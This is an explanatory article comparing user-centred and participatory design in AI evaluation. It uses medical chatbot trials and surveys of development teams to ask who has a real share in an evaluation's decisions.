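# User-centred and participatory design in evaluating AI systems: who counts as a co-creator

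## Two ways of involving users, and what an evaluation decides

User-centred design and participatory design are two ways of involving people in making technology. In user-centred design, experts study the people who will use a product, test it with them and make the final decisions. In participatory design, which many practitioners call co-design, the people who use a system or live with its effects share in the decisions. Both approaches developed alongside office and factory computing. Organisations now use both to design and evaluate artificial intelligence (AI). An evaluation is any systematic measurement or judgement of an AI system's performance or its effects on people.

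Suppose a city wants to offer tenants a chatbot that answers questions about housing. A user-centred team would interview tenants, write a set of test questions, watch forty tenants try the chatbot, count the correct answers and decide whether the score was good enough to launch. In a participatory project, tenants would also help decide what to test. They might care less about the average score than about whether a family facing eviction gets the right deadline, and they would vote on whether one wrong deadline in fifty is tolerable. The same forty tenants could take part in either project and type the same questions, but the team would have to act on their judgement only in the participatory one.

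### Experts who study users

In 1985 John Gould and Clayton Lewis published *Designing for Usability*, which drew three principles from work on office software at IBM. Designers should focus early on users and their tasks by meeting users in person and watching them work. They should measure how people perform simple tasks on a prototype, using measures such as learning time, errors and requests for help, and compare the results with targets set in advance. They should also iterate, fixing the problems that testing exposes and testing again as often as necessary.

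*Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles* (Cockton, 2008) recounts an episode from the IBM voicemail project in which these ideas took shape. During testing, a user suggested a reminder for messages that still needed action, and IBM built one. The user had a good idea, but the designers decided whether to adopt it.

Cockton is not persuaded by the principles' track record. Gould and Lewis arrived at them while the voicemail project was already running, so its success cannot show what happens when a team applies them from the start. Cockton also finds few examples, if any, in which early study of users or formal measurement clearly made the difference. He reads the principles partly as a bid for power inside IBM, where Gould and Lewis wanted a single group to control the whole user interface. The contest for that control was between usability specialists and other engineers, and did not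 include users.

User-centred design has since become an international standard, ISO 9241-210. The International Organization for Standardization published the current version as *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) and confirmed it in 2025. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023). The ISO drafters prefer the term "human-centred" because designers should also consider people other than users, but they concede that the two terms often mean the same in practice. The standard has six principles: designers should understand users, their tasks and their surroundings; involve users throughout; let evaluation drive the design; work in repeated rounds; attend to the whole experience of use; and build a team with varied skills.

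The standard leaves open how much say users get. It recommends that their involvement be "active", but this can mean taking part in design, supplying data or evaluating proposed solutions, so a company that only watches customers work through a prototype meets the description. To conform, a project must meet the standard's requirements, which include evaluation from the users' perspective. It must also state whether it followed the recommendations that apply to it, but it can conform without following them.

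The Bureau of Indian Standards text is more definite about evaluation. It says that experienced evaluators should carry it out if the results are to be valid. One sample target is that 90% of the intended users can divert an incoming call to voicemail. Evaluators may test with users, or usability specialists may inspect the design without users present, which is quicker and cheaper. However, the text warns that inspection results become less reliable as the inspectors' knowledge and experience differ more from those of real users.

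The standard defines a user as anyone who operates a system, works with its output or maintains it. For AI, it helps to separate end-users, decision subjects and domain experts. An end-user operates the system or acts on its output, like a letting agent who reads a risk score for a prospective tenant. The tenant is a decision subject, a person about whom the system makes or informs a decision, and may never see the screen. A housing lawyer whom the developer hires to check the scores is a domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the field. Evaluators may call all of them "users" or "stakeholders", though the three groups may want very different things from the evaluation.

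### Workers who wanted a say

Participatory design grew out of the labour movement. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) describes how computers spread through industry, trade and offices in the 1970s and 1980s, and how many occupational groups feared losing control of their work and eventually their jobs. Printers were among the hardest hit. Unions in Britain and the United States mostly resisted the new machines, but Nordic unions thought their members could keep their occupations if the technology was developed on workers' terms.

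The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union made the first attempt, resolving at its 1970 annual meeting to study new technology from the workers' side. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard did the work with Olav Terje Bergo between 1971 and 1973. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without employers. It led to technology agreements, textbooks and training courses, according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*. A Norwegian law in force from 1977, which grew out of separate joint projects between unions and employers, went further. It required employers to keep workers informed about the systems used to plan their work, and emphasised that workers should take part in designing them.

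Union projects in Sweden and Denmark followed, but the unions had little room to get what they wanted by negotiating over machines that somebody else had already designed. So in the next project, UTOPIA, which began in 1981, researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design a computer system for laying out newspaper pages. About fifteen people took part, on behalf of unions that represented some 120,000 skilled workers in five countries.

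The researchers began with formal descriptions of the system, but the printers found these too abstract to work with. The researchers then switched to mock-ups, using paper boxes for the mouse and laser printer and large drawings for the screens. The printers used these to show how they would do the job instead of having to explain it. This work led to a specification for a supplier owned by the Swedish state. The supplier tried out a pilot system at some newspapers, but ran short of capital and never finished a commercial product.

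UTOPIA's second result matters more for evaluation, because workers helped write the criteria for judging the machines they would use. In 1983 the project published requirements that workers should set for any new technology or reorganisation, and unions used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations.

However, giving one group a share in decisions can leave others out. Newspapers also employed women who typed up on computers what journalists had written on typewriters. The new technology threatened their jobs, and other researchers had argued that these typists could take over some of the printers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig find it hard to see any trace of that argument in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. They conclude that the project strengthened one craft at the expense of women and unskilled men, and so did not bring workplace democracy in the full sense. This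 criticism is serious and applies to any project that treats one organised group as representing all users.

### Subjects, partners and "co-creation"

Sanders and Stappers (2008), in *Co-creation and the new landscapes of design*, describe two traditions, the "user as subject", which Americans led, and the "user as partner", which came from northern Europe. In the first, users are largely passive, carrying out tasks that researchers set or giving opinions on other people's ideas. In the second, users help produce the ideas as experts on their own experience, and the researcher gives them the means to express themselves instead of interpreting them for the designers. In one project, for example, nurses used a three-dimensional kit to lay out the patient room they would like to work in.

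Sanders and Stappers use "co-creation" for any creative act that two or more people share. Co-design is the special case in which designers and people without design training work together across the whole design process. They report that marketing departments were already using "co-creation" for things like websites where customers pick the colours of their shoes. The IBM tester who suggested a reminder was a co-creator in this broad sense.

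A definition that wide is of little use for comparing evaluations, because almost everyone who takes part would qualify. Under the stricter definition used here, a co-creator must have a real share in at least one decision in an evaluation, so supplying data or opinions is not enough. This definition includes UTOPIA's printers but not the IBM tester.

Current guidance on AI makes much the same distinction. CDAC Network's *Co-design vs. User-Centred Design for AI Solutions*, a factsheet for humanitarian organisations, contrasts user-centred design, in which designers consult people but keep the final say, with co-design, in which affected communities are equal partners throughout development, implementation and governance.

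Participatory designers who work with users as equal partners are still responsible for knowing what the technology can do and for judging what participants can and cannot contribute. Sanders and Stappers expect design skills to become more important under co-design, because someone has to give the ideas form and build the tools other people use to express theirs. They also don't think every user will want the role, since that depends on the person's expertise, interest and creativity.

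### How much say

There are many levels of participation between asking people for their opinion and handing them control. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) divides participation into eight rungs, using examples from American programmes against poverty and urban decay.

| Level | Rungs, from the bottom up | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Attend, while officials win their support or try to "cure" them |
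| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Listen, speak and, on the placation rung, advise; officials still decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Bargain with officials, hold most of the seats or run the programme |

Surveys and user tests usually sit on the consultation rung. Survey after survey in poor neighbourhoods had found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most of them answered without knowing their options. They assumed that a small request stood the best chance, and if they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. The surveys may well have recorded the answers accurately, but the problem was what officials had told people before asking.

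Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither citizens nor officials all share the same interests. The experience of UTOPIA's typists illustrates the same point. The same practice can also appear on any rung. For example, officials may hire local residents for their skills or to keep them quiet.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reduces the range of participation in AI to four modes. Designers *consult* people by collecting their preferences, for instance when they ask them to rank a list of policies. They *include* people by having them deliberate about options that experts have defined, and *collaborate* with people by having them help create the options. People *own* a project when they shape the process as well as decide its outcome. Delgado and colleagues offer the modes as a way to describe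 what a project does, and do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.

They then applied the scheme to 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. Every project let participants shape the user interface. Only eight gave them any input into the model, such as the features it uses or the threshold at which it flags a case, and only eight involved them with the aim of shaping the system's scope and purpose. None allowed them to rule out AI as a solution. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 met the participants just once. The researchers on these projects chose to describe their methods as participatory, so ordinary commercial practice probably gives users even less say. Critics call the worst cases participation-washing, which means presenting a process as participatory when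 the people in it had no influence on its decisions.

### The case for each approach

User-centred designers have decent reasons for keeping decisions in their own hands. Somebody has to answer for the product. In safety-critical systems, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, whether the system does its job can matter more than what users prefer. Results also have to be comparable. If one group of tenants grades a chatbot on politeness and another grades its successor on accuracy, nobody can tell whether the second chatbot is better. Fixed tasks, fixed targets and trained evaluators prevent this problem.

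Involving users also takes money and other people's time. A researcher who worked on allocating resources told Delgado and colleagues that you cannot have people voting a hundred times a day on where each resource should go. Another admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought that was better than nothing. University researchers had to publish quickly and work in semesters, while company researchers had to meet targets set from above. Sanders and Stappers suspect that hierarchy is another obstacle in companies, because people who have done well while in control find it very difficult to give control up.

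The argument for participation is partly that users know things planners don't. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in how to be better consumers. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and that their shops were often the only places in the neighbourhood to cash a welfare cheque. They and the planners agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit services instead. A careful trial of the lessons would have measured how much residents learned, but might never have revealed that lessons were the wrong idea. Arnstein tells this story under consultation, so even a low rung of her ladder can change a plan when officials are willing to listen, though nothing obliged them to in Denver.

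Bjerknes and Bratteteig cite three reasons for user participation that Scandinavian researchers had set out by 1977: it improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it gives people realistic expectations and so reduces resistance, and it lets members of an organisation take part in decisions likely to affect their work. An employer can accept the first two reasons and still make every decision alone. The third reason is about rights and applies whether or not participation improves the system, so evidence about the system's quality can't settle it.

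The two sides conflict less than it might appear. For results to be comparable, somebody has to set the criteria before the test and keep them fixed, but that person need not be an engineer. Tenants could choose the criteria, and trained evaluators could apply them in the same way to every chatbot on the market. The time participation takes is a harder problem. People have jobs and families and cannot share in every decision, so it is important to know which ones they do share in.

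### Five decisions and three signs of standing

An evaluation involves at least five decisions. For the city's chatbot they would look like this:

1. What to examine. The city could test whether the answers are accurate, whether tenants who rely on them keep their homes, or whether a chatbot is a sensible idea in the first place.
2. Which criteria and measures to use. Somebody has to define a correct answer and set the pass mark.
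3. Who gathers the evidence. Staff can run a prepared list of questions. Tenants can bring their own, and may hit on failures that no member of staff would think to look for.
4. Who judges the evidence. Two people can read the same vague reply and disagree about whether it is prudent or useless.
5. What follows. The city may launch the chatbot, repair it, scrap it or file the findings and carry on.

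This list is meant to help compare evaluations and is not an established standard. It overlaps with the questions Delgado and colleagues ask about design projects, such as who takes part and which decisions are open to them.

Counting the decisions that users share would be misleading, because some matter far more than others. Gathering evidence can take most of the hours yet give users very little power. The first two decisions limit everything after them. In the playground surveys, officials had already excluded health insurance as an option, so even an honest count of the answers could not restore it. A group can also help decide what a good system looks like without having a say in the last decision. UTOPIA's printers helped to specify the system they wanted, but what happened to it then depended on a supplier's finances.

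The second decision matters most in an audit, which is an evaluation that checks a system against stated criteria and documents the evidence. Workers can carry out audits as well as companies and regulators, and some gig workers now audit the algorithms that set their pay. The ISO standard makes a related distinction between verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. The city's chatbot might agree with the published housing rules in 98 answers out of 100 and pass an audit on that criterion, while tenants keep missing deadlines because they can't follow the wording. A looser evaluation, in which tenants used the chatbot and reported their problems, might reveal this. The audit would reveal it only if someone had made clear wording one of the criteria. But an audit also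 produces a documented trail that outsiders can check and that the city would find harder to dismiss than a collection of complaints.

Besides the decisions, three things indicate the standing of the people an evaluation brings in: pay, credit and ownership of the results. Pay was already an issue when Arnstein was writing. A woman in one of the neighbourhoods Arnstein describes complained that nothing ever came of the surveys, except that "the surveyer gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done". Some communities had begun to demand a fee. But pay does not prove influence. Arnstein also reports that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them.

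Credit means that the published work names its contributors, unless they prefer to stay anonymous, as workers who criticise an employer's software may well do. Ownership means that contributors can keep the findings, publish them and use them for their own purposes. The Nordic unions could use UTOPIA's requirements when negotiating with an employer, but a tenant whose test sessions stay in a software company's files has no findings to use.

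## Medical chatbots tested on members of the public

Tests of medical chatbots on members of the public are a clear example of user-centred evaluation in AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help people without medical training decide what to do about their symptoms. A team led from the University of Oxford ran the study between August and October 2024 and released the results as a preprint in 2025, before journal publication.

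### The Oxford trial

Three doctors revised ten short scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, until all three agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

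The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once per scenario. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two scenarios, written as though the symptoms were their own, then said which service they needed and which conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

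Participants who used an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. None of the LLM groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all answers on level of care were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The same models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. On average they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%.

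| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The scoring may explain part of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain why the models mentioned relevant conditions less often when a person asked the questions.

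### Where the advice got lost

Participants did not always give the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were in the answer key. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were in the key, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

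The models were also erratic. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. Some participants, however, redirected the conversation after a mistake, and one seems to have withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it.

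Staff using prepared questions would probably have missed most of this, because whoever wrote them would have known which symptoms mattered.

### Exams and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow, so developers often rely on substitutes such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The Oxford team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario for which its human users scored below 20%.

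Another substitute is a simulated patient. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three models, ten times for each scenario and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the human results.

Across scenarios, the simulated scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores, and those for level of care were only weakly related. Developers therefore could not have corrected the overly generous simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount, or used them to find out which scenarios people would struggle with.

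One reason is that the same model played every patient. In 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and LLM, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, while real people varied much more. The instructions called for plain language and short messages but did not include the habits that caused problems for real people, such as leaving out an important symptom or asking only whether stress could be the cause.

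### Newer models, and few trials with users

Current models are far more capable than the three older ones tested, so the trial's percentages are not a reliable measure of today's chatbots. But more medical knowledge may not solve the problem, since the tested models already named a relevant condition nearly every time when working alone. There appears to be no published randomised trial of members of the public using a model released in 2026. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed a similar trial in July 2025, comparing AI with ordinary internet search. The registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants, but the team does not seem to have published results.

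*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether chatbots can get more information out of people. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users who had symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were about 28% more accurate on average. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts, though the doctors could not ask questions of their own.

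This suggests that better interviewing can fix much of the first failure in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues did not test whether it fixes the second, because they scored the chatbot's list and not what the user understood or did next.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 patients who had urgent-care appointments in Boston. The chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Doctors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which counts 98 patients rather than 100. The patients were very satisfied, but without a control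 group the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had left them better off.

OpenAI launched a consumer product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, varying the details to produce 960 replies. In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. No users took part in the test, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects how often a model appears to fail. The product may do better or worse with real patients, who can leave out symptoms but can also answer questions.

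### What doctors can judge and what patients can

OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench dates from May 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's replies. A rubric might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and deduct them for suggesting a dangerous dose. Other groups have done similar work in India, where cultural experts have written rubrics for one benchmark and communities have contributed health questions to another.

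HealthBench covers far more situations than the ten in the Oxford trial, and a developer can rerun it on every new model. On HealthBench, the best models had doubled their average scores within a year but were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information, a weakness that fits the Oxford transcripts. Because its conversations are fixed, HealthBench can reward a model for asking a good question but can't show whether a worried person would answer it properly.

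Doctors can judge whether a reply is accurate, whether it omits something dangerous and how urgent the problem is, but most patients can't. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters, but the Oxford participants also had difficulty telling good suggestions from bad ones.

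In the same ratings, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand the more accurate and complete the physicians thought they were, which suggests that doctors might overlook whether an answer is clear. An answer could meet every criterion in a medical rubric and still leave someone unsure whether to go to hospital that night. Patients are also the ones who know what frightens them, what they can afford and whether they are likely to follow the advice.

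Doctors and patients may disagree about how well they communicated. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave randomly chosen patients at a hospital in Sichuan access to a chatbot before their appointments. Doctors reported that patients who had used AI were easier to communicate with. The patients with access, however, found communication less smooth and were less satisfied with the visit, which a survey of doctors alone would not have shown. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

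### Who decided what in the Oxford trial

The researchers chose what to examine. Doctors decided on the scenarios and the right answers, and the researchers turned these into a score. Members of the public supplied the evidence by typing messages and choosing a level of care. The researchers then compared the participants' answers with the doctors' and concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care.

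The researchers recommended that developers test medical chatbots with real users before any public release. The University of Oxford (2026) likened this to clinical trials of new medicines. But neither the researchers nor the participants could make a company run such tests.

Participants did affect some details. After three small pilot studies with people from the same population, the team changed the instructions and rewrote the scenarios in the second person. As with the voicemail reminder at IBM, though, the team decided what to change. Participants received £2.25 each and remained anonymous. The data are free for anyone to download, but few participants are likely to have a use for them.

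On the strict definition, then, the doctors were co-creators of this evaluation and the public were not.

### Does a controlled trial need experts in charge?

The trial needed to assign participants to groups at random. If they had chosen their own groups, the LLM groups might have filled up with people who already liked chatbots, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of the tool from differences between the people using it. The four groups also needed the same scenarios and answer key for their scores to be comparable.

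A patient's opinion does not determine whether a diagnosis is correct. Someone with a bleed around the brain may be reassured by advice to lie down in a dark room, but following it could kill them. Letting participants vote on the right answers would therefore have made the trial worse.

These arguments justify expert control over who gets which tool and over the medical facts, but they do not show that experts alone should choose what to measure. The result that made LLMs look worse than a search engine was about naming a condition, which patients don't always need to do. A woman who goes to hospital with a blood clot in her lung, thinking it is a heart attack, has made the right decision. LLM users did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, which matters more to what happens next.

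Patients might have asked for other measures, such as whether the advice frightened them unnecessarily or whether they could get the appointment it recommended. The published results include participants' trust in LLMs but neither of these measures.

Hospital trials can track more of the consequences. In Sichuan, offering a chatbot reduced the share of visits that led to a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Chen and colleagues do not judge whether these changes were good for patients overall. Some patients would be glad to take fewer drugs, while others would resent paying for another test, and hospital records don't show how each patient felt.

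Another Chinese trial shows that patients can help choose the measures without compromising the randomisation. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 patients and carers and 16 community health workers, who helped to shape the trial, the criteria for judging the chatbot and the chatbot itself, which was based on GPT-4o mini. One criterion was whether a consultation lasted as long as the person expected, which a panel of doctors might not have thought to include. In rural pilots, poor connections in some mountainous areas meant that only four in ten consultations were completed, a problem that checking the chatbot's responses against an answer key would not have revealed.

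The researchers then randomly assigned people to use the chatbot with or without short training videos, and analysed results for 2,113 of them. Those who had the videos scored 2.95 for awareness of their health needs, against 2.34 for the others. Both groups used the chatbot, so the random assignment tested the videos, not whether the chatbot was better than a search engine or a doctor. The researchers had ruled out an ordinary-care control group because doctors were scarce and reluctant to record their routine work. After the trial they added a comparison with anonymised conversations from ordinary care and telemedicine, but this is weaker evidence because it lacked random assignment. Awareness of health needs is also a softer measure than choosing the right level of care. A trial could use both kinds of measure if doctors decide which answers are safe and patients add the outcomes they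 care about before recruitment begins.

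## How development teams involve people outside the company

A company team that arranges a test also has a product to finish and customers to satisfy, whereas the researchers who ran the Oxford trial were not selling a chatbot. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares what company teams do with what official guidance recommends. It draws on 56 documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, Amnesty International and the White House, as well as a survey of 130 people who had worked on AI systems and interviews with ten of them.

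Most of the organisations recommend involving stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in a system. Twenty-six of the 29 want to give people outside the developing company more power over decisions, and 26 want developers to understand the setting where people will use the system. Fewer mention public trust (16) or public scrutiny (15).

### Whom the teams involved

Survey respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on. For that system, 58% had involved typical end-users and 23% had involved domain experts. Only 11% had involved people who were affected by the system but did not use it, though 32% said it would affect such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said the system would affect them.

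The published percentages also show how many respondents involved a group that they themselves expected to affect:

| Group | Respondents who expected an effect on the group | How many of them involved it |
|---|---|---|
| End-users | 97 | 60 |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 42 | 6 |
| General public | 37 | 3 |

Kallina and colleagues conclude that expecting to affect a group made no difference to whether a team involved it, but their survey is too small to be sure of that. Of the 42 respondents who expected their system to affect non-users, six (14%) reported contact with them, compared with 9% of respondents who expected no such effect. A survey of this size could easily miss a real difference that small. Still, the other 36 reported no contact with people they believed their system would affect.

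The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which both usually come late in development. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened once there was something to show. None described working out a system's purpose with its intended users or with others it would affect. Nearly all said their own managers, or a client's, had set the purpose, and only three had used outside feedback to check whether it was worth pursuing. Like the voicemail testers at IBM, these companies' users mostly supply evidence after somebody else has decided what the product is for.

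The survey has weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, which the Oxford team also used. Prolific could not pick out AI practitioners directly, so Kallina's team relied on screening questions. A quarter of the respondents had less than a year's experience with AI systems, 84% lived in Europe and 82% were men. Some respondents may not have known what colleagues in other departments did, so the survey could have missed some involvement. But the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it, so ordinary practice may well involve outsiders even less.

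### Commercial reasons

The respondents' most common reasons for involving people were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%) and to meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Legal requirements were cited by 28%, but those respondents ranked them second among their reasons. Nine of the ten interviewees described involving people as a way to meet a client's needs or to find out whether a product would sell.

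Watching customers use a product probably helps a team build a better one, and users are often the first to suffer when it fails. But even a company that listens carefully to its customers may not hear from its users. About two-thirds of the systems in the survey were for use inside an organisation, either the respondent's employer or a client. In such organisations, a manager may choose a system that the employees who use it would not have chosen.

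Eight interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed about the product. One interviewee, who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, said management would act a little "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers", and described pressure to get the answers management wanted. Such pressure is bad practice in user-centred design too, where setting targets before testing makes it harder to explain away a poor result.

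Kallina and colleagues left out guidance written by companies because they wanted to compare commercial practice with the aims of organisations that have no product to sell. Some gap between the two is therefore unsurprising. Their survey is good evidence that commercial teams rarely do what outside bodies recommend, but it can't show whether the teams keep their own companies' promises.

### Projects that share decisions

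*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, most of them in public, civic or humanitarian work. Unlike the survey, the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for affected people, community representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, its deployment or its oversight. It excludes projects that test with users but give them no such influence.

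This rule would probably exclude most of the prototype tests in the survey, and the Oxford trial too if members of the public were the only outsiders considered. The rule is close to the strict definition of a co-creator, but the atlas applies it to whole projects rather than to each person in them.

Mushkani recorded the stages at which people took part, counting a project more than once if it involved them at several:

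| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Delgado and colleagues found that participants rarely had any input into the model. Participants can contribute more easily to evaluation, because they can judge a system's answer or decision without knowing how to build the system.

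Yet Mushkani classes only six of the projects as participatory audits. Each project has one type but can have several stages, so most of the projects in which people helped with evaluation appear under other types, such as community-led work (39 projects), co-design (26) or participatory governance (22).

The atlas builds on an earlier review of 95 projects and adds cases found mainly through English- and German-language sources. Mushkani stresses that it is not a census. Four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 entries. Projects with a communications team, or a funder that requires reports, are easier to find than those run by local groups that keep their records on paper. A company that gave its users a veto but published nothing about it would not appear. Mushkani also marks 24 entries as borderline cases that need further review.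 The atlas therefore does not show that 44% of participatory AI projects, let alone of all AI projects, involve people in evaluation.

### Participation-washing and honest consultation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", their term for both exploiting people's work and consulting them emptily. Someone who identifies traffic lights to prove they are human may be helping to train an image-recognition system, usually without pay and often without knowing it.

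More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped to check the roughly 14 million images in the benchmark ImageNet, according to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). Researchers used the labelled images to train image-recognition models and compare their performance. The workers' judgements helped to determine which answers counted as correct, but they were contributors rather than co-creators because they had no say in what the benchmark measured or how anyone used it.

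Consultation can also be done for show. Some cities require public workshops before they approve a building project, and Sloane and colleagues point out that planners can hold the workshops and ignore what people tell them. They also note that a company may consult people carefully while developing a system, then sell it in places where it has consulted nobody. For example, tenants in one city could help test a housing chatbot, and the supplier could use that testing to promote it to another city with different eviction rules.

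Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, argue that developers should not confuse participation with consultation, inclusion or labour. They trace this danger to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs to make their orders appear to have local consent.

Companies can exploit even genuine participation. Over 400 people from more than 20 countries joined Masakhane, an online community that works on language technology for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, collected and evaluated the data, and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues see a risk that companies with more computing power will use the results to improve their products and give little back. Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days, then refused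 to hand the data to companies, insisting that any technology built with it should primarily benefit Māori.

Consultation is not dishonest in itself. Sloane and colleagues accept that short-term consultation is sometimes the most feasible option, provided that it suits the setting and reaches the right people. In Denver, it was enough to change the planners' minds. A company that watches thirty customers use a prototype and then makes its own decision misleads nobody if it says so, but it is participation-washing if the company describes the test as giving the community a voice in the product.

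Mushkani proposes that projects state who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. Kallina and colleagues suggest reserving the term "participatory development" for projects that involve affected non-users and communities at particular risk, and calling the consultation of specialists "expert involvement". Neither proposal guarantees that participants gain influence, but both would make exaggerated claims about participation easier to challenge.

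Accusing a company of participation-washing also requires evidence of what it claimed. The practitioner survey covered what teams did but not how their employers described it to the public. Most respondents gave plainly commercial reasons for involving people outside the company, so it would be unfair to accuse them of washing. The stronger criticism is that they left out people they knew their systems would affect, a problem that remains even if a company describes its usability tests accurately.

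### People without an account

A company can reach its customers by email or through a feedback button in its app. It is harder to reach people who are affected by a tool but don't use it. For example, a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through a screening tool usually has no account or contract with the tool's developer, and may not know the developer's name. Development teams can also leave out people whom the tool's users meet every day. One research project built a tool for healthcare workers without recruiting patients, because patients were hard to engage and had only an indirect relationship with the tool.

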